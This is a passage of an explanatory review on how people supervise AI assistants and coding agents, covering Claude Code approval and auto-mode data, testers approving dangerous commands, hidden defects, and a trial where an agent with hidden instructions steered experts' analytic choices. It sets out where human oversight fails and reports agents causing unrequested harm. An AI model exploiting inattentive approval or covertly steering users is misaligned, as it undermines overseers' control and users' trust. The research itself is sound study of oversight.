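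On the LSAT questions, accuracy was about the same with stated probabilities as without them. Probabilities can help only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on the task and people know how to use the numbers. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the puzzle solvers' accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the next highest, and otherwise kept their own. This suggests that they made less use of the probabilities than they could have, but the calculation reanalysed the same people's responses, so the rule needs a test on new participants.

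Knowing when to doubt an answer doesn't help much if the user has no better one. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers who rejected a model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved readers' estimates of whether it was right, but not the answers they chose. Better estimates would be more useful outside the laboratory, where people can look things up or ask an expert.

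### Thinking first and checking afterwards

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance and could improve the combined performance of person and AI. Users can compare the AI's answer with their own and look more closely where the two differ. A user with no idea of the answer will gain little from this.

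In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The more confident they had been in their own answer at first, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one from the AI.

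That habit is useful only if people are surer when they are right. Participants had read that the AI was about 76% accurate. If that was true for these puzzles, they would have done far better by copying all of its answers. Answering first may have made them stick to their own mistakes, but everyone did so, and the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse otherwise.

Feedback on individual answers is the most direct way to address unnoticed errors. This feedback allowed the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game to learn which of Marvin's answers to accept.

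A user of a language model can get some of the same feedback by thoroughly checking a sample of answers. She should pick them at random, because if she checks only those that look suspicious, she will miss the convincing errors. She should also keep a separate count for each kind of question. If she checks 50 answers to one kind of question and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 11% and 33%. Even this rough estimate takes a lot of work, and she may have to repeat it after the model's next update.

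## Coding agents: how supervision changes with experience

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands, often many in a row. A wrong answer from a language-model assistant does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent acts by itself. If it deletes the wrong folder, the user may notice only when she looks for her files. So she has to decide how much to let the agent do before she checks its work, as well as judge what it tells her.

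Much of the data on how people make this decision comes from the AI company Anthropic, which has studied customers of its own coding agent, Claude Code.

### Approving, approving in advance and interrupting

A user types a request, and the agent works until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic calls this a turn. Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

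Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program that rounds wages incorrectly. The agent asks permission to edit a file, and she reads the proposed change and approves it. It then asks permission to run the tests. She can answer each request separately, or make a standing rule that it may always run the tests. She can also approve everything in advance, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and come back when the change is finished. In each case, she can interrupt the agent while it is working.

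A user who approves an action before the agent takes it can prevent a mistake, but if she relies on interrupting the agent, she has to be watching and may be too late.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how these habits change. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

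Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring. That would be unusual, because operators in the milk plant watched the automation less as they trusted it more.

But the same figures could arise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers but only 30 of the others reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%. The heaviest users were also far from typical. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

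Default settings could explain part of the rise too. A new user had to approve each action unless she changed the settings, and one who wanted auto-approval from the start may have taken a while to find it. Her reliance would then increase while her trust stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

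Longer turns might have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about 5 actions for apparent novices at the task and 12 for apparent experts. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the agent, so this calculation only illustrates how much the choice of unit matters.

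Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The technology news site The Decoder summarized the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

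### How closely people watch

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, reports interviews with 12 daily users of agents about what they do while an agent works. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. Eleven also switched to other work while they waited.

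Other developers preferred to check at particular moments. In *Rasoi* (2026), which tested a tool that displays changes to a program's structure, developers looked at the display mainly after the agent had made a large change or failed to fix a bug. Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) also did not follow the whole record of the agent's actions. Some inspected it often, while others cared mostly about the final result.

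Anthropic's account therefore seems partly right. Many users keep supervising after they stop approving each step, but "active monitoring" suggests more continuous attention than most of these people gave. Occasional checks may be enough if mistakes are easy to undo, but they offer little protection against a command that causes damage within a second.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because it benefits if customers and governments become comfortable with agents that work unsupervised. The study advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. Claude, the company's own model, did much of the classification, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions. Anthropic did publish several of the objections above itself. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare similar tasks to separate a change in habits from a change in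 who uses the product.

That has since become harder, because in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. A session without approval requests may now mean only that the user kept the default.

### Why approval rates cannot show calibration

Even if experienced users trust the agent more, these figures cannot show whether they trust it the right amount. Whether it is sensible to auto-approve 40% of sessions depends on how often the agent does harm in them. To measure calibration, researchers need to know how the agent performed, including in the sessions nobody checked.

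The February study comes closest to testing whether trust is well calibrated in a comparison among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff intervened less as the agent became more capable, as they would if their trust were well calibrated. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and the two trends do not show whether interventions fell by the right amount.

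Anthropic's announcement of the new default, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), adds that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users catch harmful actions. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful and users refuse 30. Those refusals could include all 10 harmful actions, which would make the users excellent supervisors who are slightly too cautious, or none of them, in which case the requests would have protected nobody.

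Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. This fits the study of 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. It is also easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a line of code, and users may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they think it is dangerous.

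Standing rules suggest that trust often has low functional specificity. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python. A user may write such a rule because she is tired of approving harmless scripts, but it would also allow a Python program that deletes her files or sends them to a stranger.

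### Approval by habit

Measuring how many harmful actions users catch requires knowing beforehand which actions are harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor measure this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what.

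Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. At that rate, users in the example above would stop one or two of the 10 harmful actions, and nearly all of their 30 refusals would block harmless ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the complacency experiments, in which people were more likely to miss a failure that came late. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

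A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported worrying about permission requests at first, but worrying less as the agent kept asking for similar things. Each harmless request is evidence that the next will be harmless too, so it is reasonable to relax somewhat. But it is a mistake to stop reading the requests, because a dangerous one looks much like the others at a glance.

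The testers were not risking their own code, and developers may be more careful with theirs. Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default. Its evidence from real use is weaker, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and people may prefer manual approval when the work is risky. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

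### Checks that miss the defect

An agent's code can also be safe to run but still wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests did not reveal in the other two. Participants had read that the tests covered only basic functions.

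They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. Few people skipped checking altogether, but many checked the wrong thing:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
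| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code or by more general checks. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero.

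In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This may be partly because they had done some checking, and a check that finds nothing is reassuring even if it could not have found the defect.

People who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding hidden defects than people who seldom did. People more skilled in the programming language fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with an agent may teach people little about its hidden errors because nobody points them out in ordinary use, as with the assistant whose wrong answers count as successes.

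A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, one success undid the effect of a failure, whereas trust in the milk plant took several trials to recover. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

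Feedback may have helped more. After participants learned how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice or suspicion could explain some of this increase. One participant said the results made them think there might be a trap.

### Deferring on judgment calls

An agent can influence experts without making an error or leaving a hidden defect, because some of their choices have no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, measured how far experts follow an agent on such choices.

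*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. They made four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

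For each choice, a coin flip that participants did not know about decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its coin-flip choice about half the time. The result is equivalent to the agent deciding 72% of the choices and participants making the other 28% independently, matching it by chance in half of those. Many of them already had an opinion, since people who had taken a side were far more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other one.

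The agent was also assigned a preference about the final recommendation. This preference had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So the agent may have influenced the conclusion mainly through the analysis that led to it.

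These findings show that participants deferred to the agent, but not that they were wrong to do so, since both options were defensible. Participants who were nearly indifferent lost nothing by agreeing, and others may have found the agent's arguments good. To show overtrust, researchers would have to make the agent favour a worse option in some cases and see whether experts still followed it. Showing that the effect is specific to AI would also require a comparison with a human adviser who makes the same arguments.

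Deference could still harm a field as a whole. Suppose that experts working without an agent split evenly between two methods. Of a hundred studies, about 50 would use each method, and readers could see whether the conclusions depended on that choice. If every expert used an agent that favored the same method, and deferred to it as much as these participants did, about 86 of the studies would use that method. The studies would then be a poorer test of the conclusion as a group, even if each one were reasonable.

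When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This doesn't fully support KIberblick's headline that experts follow the agent without noticing, because people asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons without naming the source. Still, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so some probably underestimated the agent's influence. Either way, a client reading these justifications would rarely learn that an agent had been involved.

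### Expertise and delegation

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals from one technology company think aloud as they worked with a coding agent. The group included data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave.

The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute measure of leaving. Agents given the task without further guidance tended to produce a circular one. For example, an agent might define a likely leaver as someone who attends few meetings, then predict leaving from the number of meetings attended. Such a model appears to be over 90% accurate but does not predict who will leave. Eleven of the 15 participants who built a model submitted one with this flaw,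 including four of the six experts.

People who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. One designer sent the agent only two prompts and submitted complete work, but could not explain how the model worked. Experts averaged 51% on questions about their own solutions, and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

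Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is thin. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who finish more of the task also have more opportunity to go wrong, since only those who get as far as building a model can build a circular one. The link between delegation and poor understanding is stronger, but the time limit may have exaggerated it, as the company had given job applicants several days for the same task.

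Participants who trusted agents more before they started were more confident in their results afterwards, although their results were no better. On a five-point scale of human involvement, novices rated their usual involvement about one point higher than observers rated their involvement in the session. Experts' ratings roughly matched the observers' on average. The unfamiliar task may account for some of the novices' gap, but the gap is still a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how closely they check an agent's work.

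Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions also found that people who knew the subject succeeded more often. Sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice and 28% to 33% when the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make the user look more expert.

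In that study, experts' prompts led the agent to take more actions, while in Ma and colleagues' experiment, experts tended to be more closely involved. These results are compatible, because an expert who specifies exactly how to treat missing data has already made the important decision and can leave the agent to carry out 20 steps. The number of actions an agent takes on its own therefore does not show how many of the decisions the user made.

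### Showing users what the agent decided

A user can't review a decision she doesn't know the agent made. Someone who asks for a website to organise a shared meal may not say how many dishes a given number of guests will need, so the agent picks a formula. Pu and colleagues built a panel called Sidecar that sits beside the agent's window and lists such decisions while the agent works. It also suggests further ideas and answers questions, but it cannot change the agent's work.

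Sixteen people tried Sidecar, each doing one task with it and a similar one without. They made either short videos or simple web programs. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Their median rating for how involved they felt was 5 out of 7 with Sidecar and 3.5 without. Six people discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished, and one stopped it early.

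But mental effort also rose, from 2.5 to 5 on the same scale. One participant felt caught in a loop because new suggestions arrived before they had finished considering the last ones. A designer saw details of an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. Pu and colleagues did not report whether the finished videos and programs were better, and five participants said that novelty had contributed to their interest. The panel held people's attention for 15 minutes, but with longer use they may come to ignore it as easily as a permission request.

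Seeing an agent's decisions can also lead people to delegate more. In *Atlas* (2026), researchers who used agents for long projects said they handed over more work when they could see that the agents' decisions were relevant and productive. One reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. That trust may be well calibrated if the recommendations were good. But the analysts in the randomized trial also heard reasons, and they mostly adopted a preference chosen by coin flip.

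### Does supervising agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. People who answer one request after another stop paying attention. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what is going on and gradually lose the skill to judge it. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when it fails.

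They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such work, whether or not it is right.

A different view is that approving each step was never effective oversight, so people lose little by giving it up. Anthropic argued in February that what matters is being able to intervene when necessary, and that requiring approval for each step would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later test supports this view better than the usage data did, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

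The same test partly supports Mitchell and colleagues, because refusals fell further as the number of requests increased. But that decline happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. A loss of skill over months or years would be more serious, but the evidence for it comes largely from other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as writing essays. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at finding defects than other participants, though with 36 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

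Skill remains a concern when users stop approving each step, because they still have to recognise when they need to intervene. In that experiment, the better programmers were the ones who could. An automated check can block a command that would delete a database, but it can't determine whether refunds should reduce a customer's balance unless someone has specified what the program is for.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and take breaks from supervising. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. A company could test both views by planting errors for a year while a random half of its developers programmed without the agent one day a week. If only the developers who always used the agent caught fewer errors over time, that would be evidence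 of lost skill. If both groups caught few errors from the first week, their approval was never much of a safeguard.
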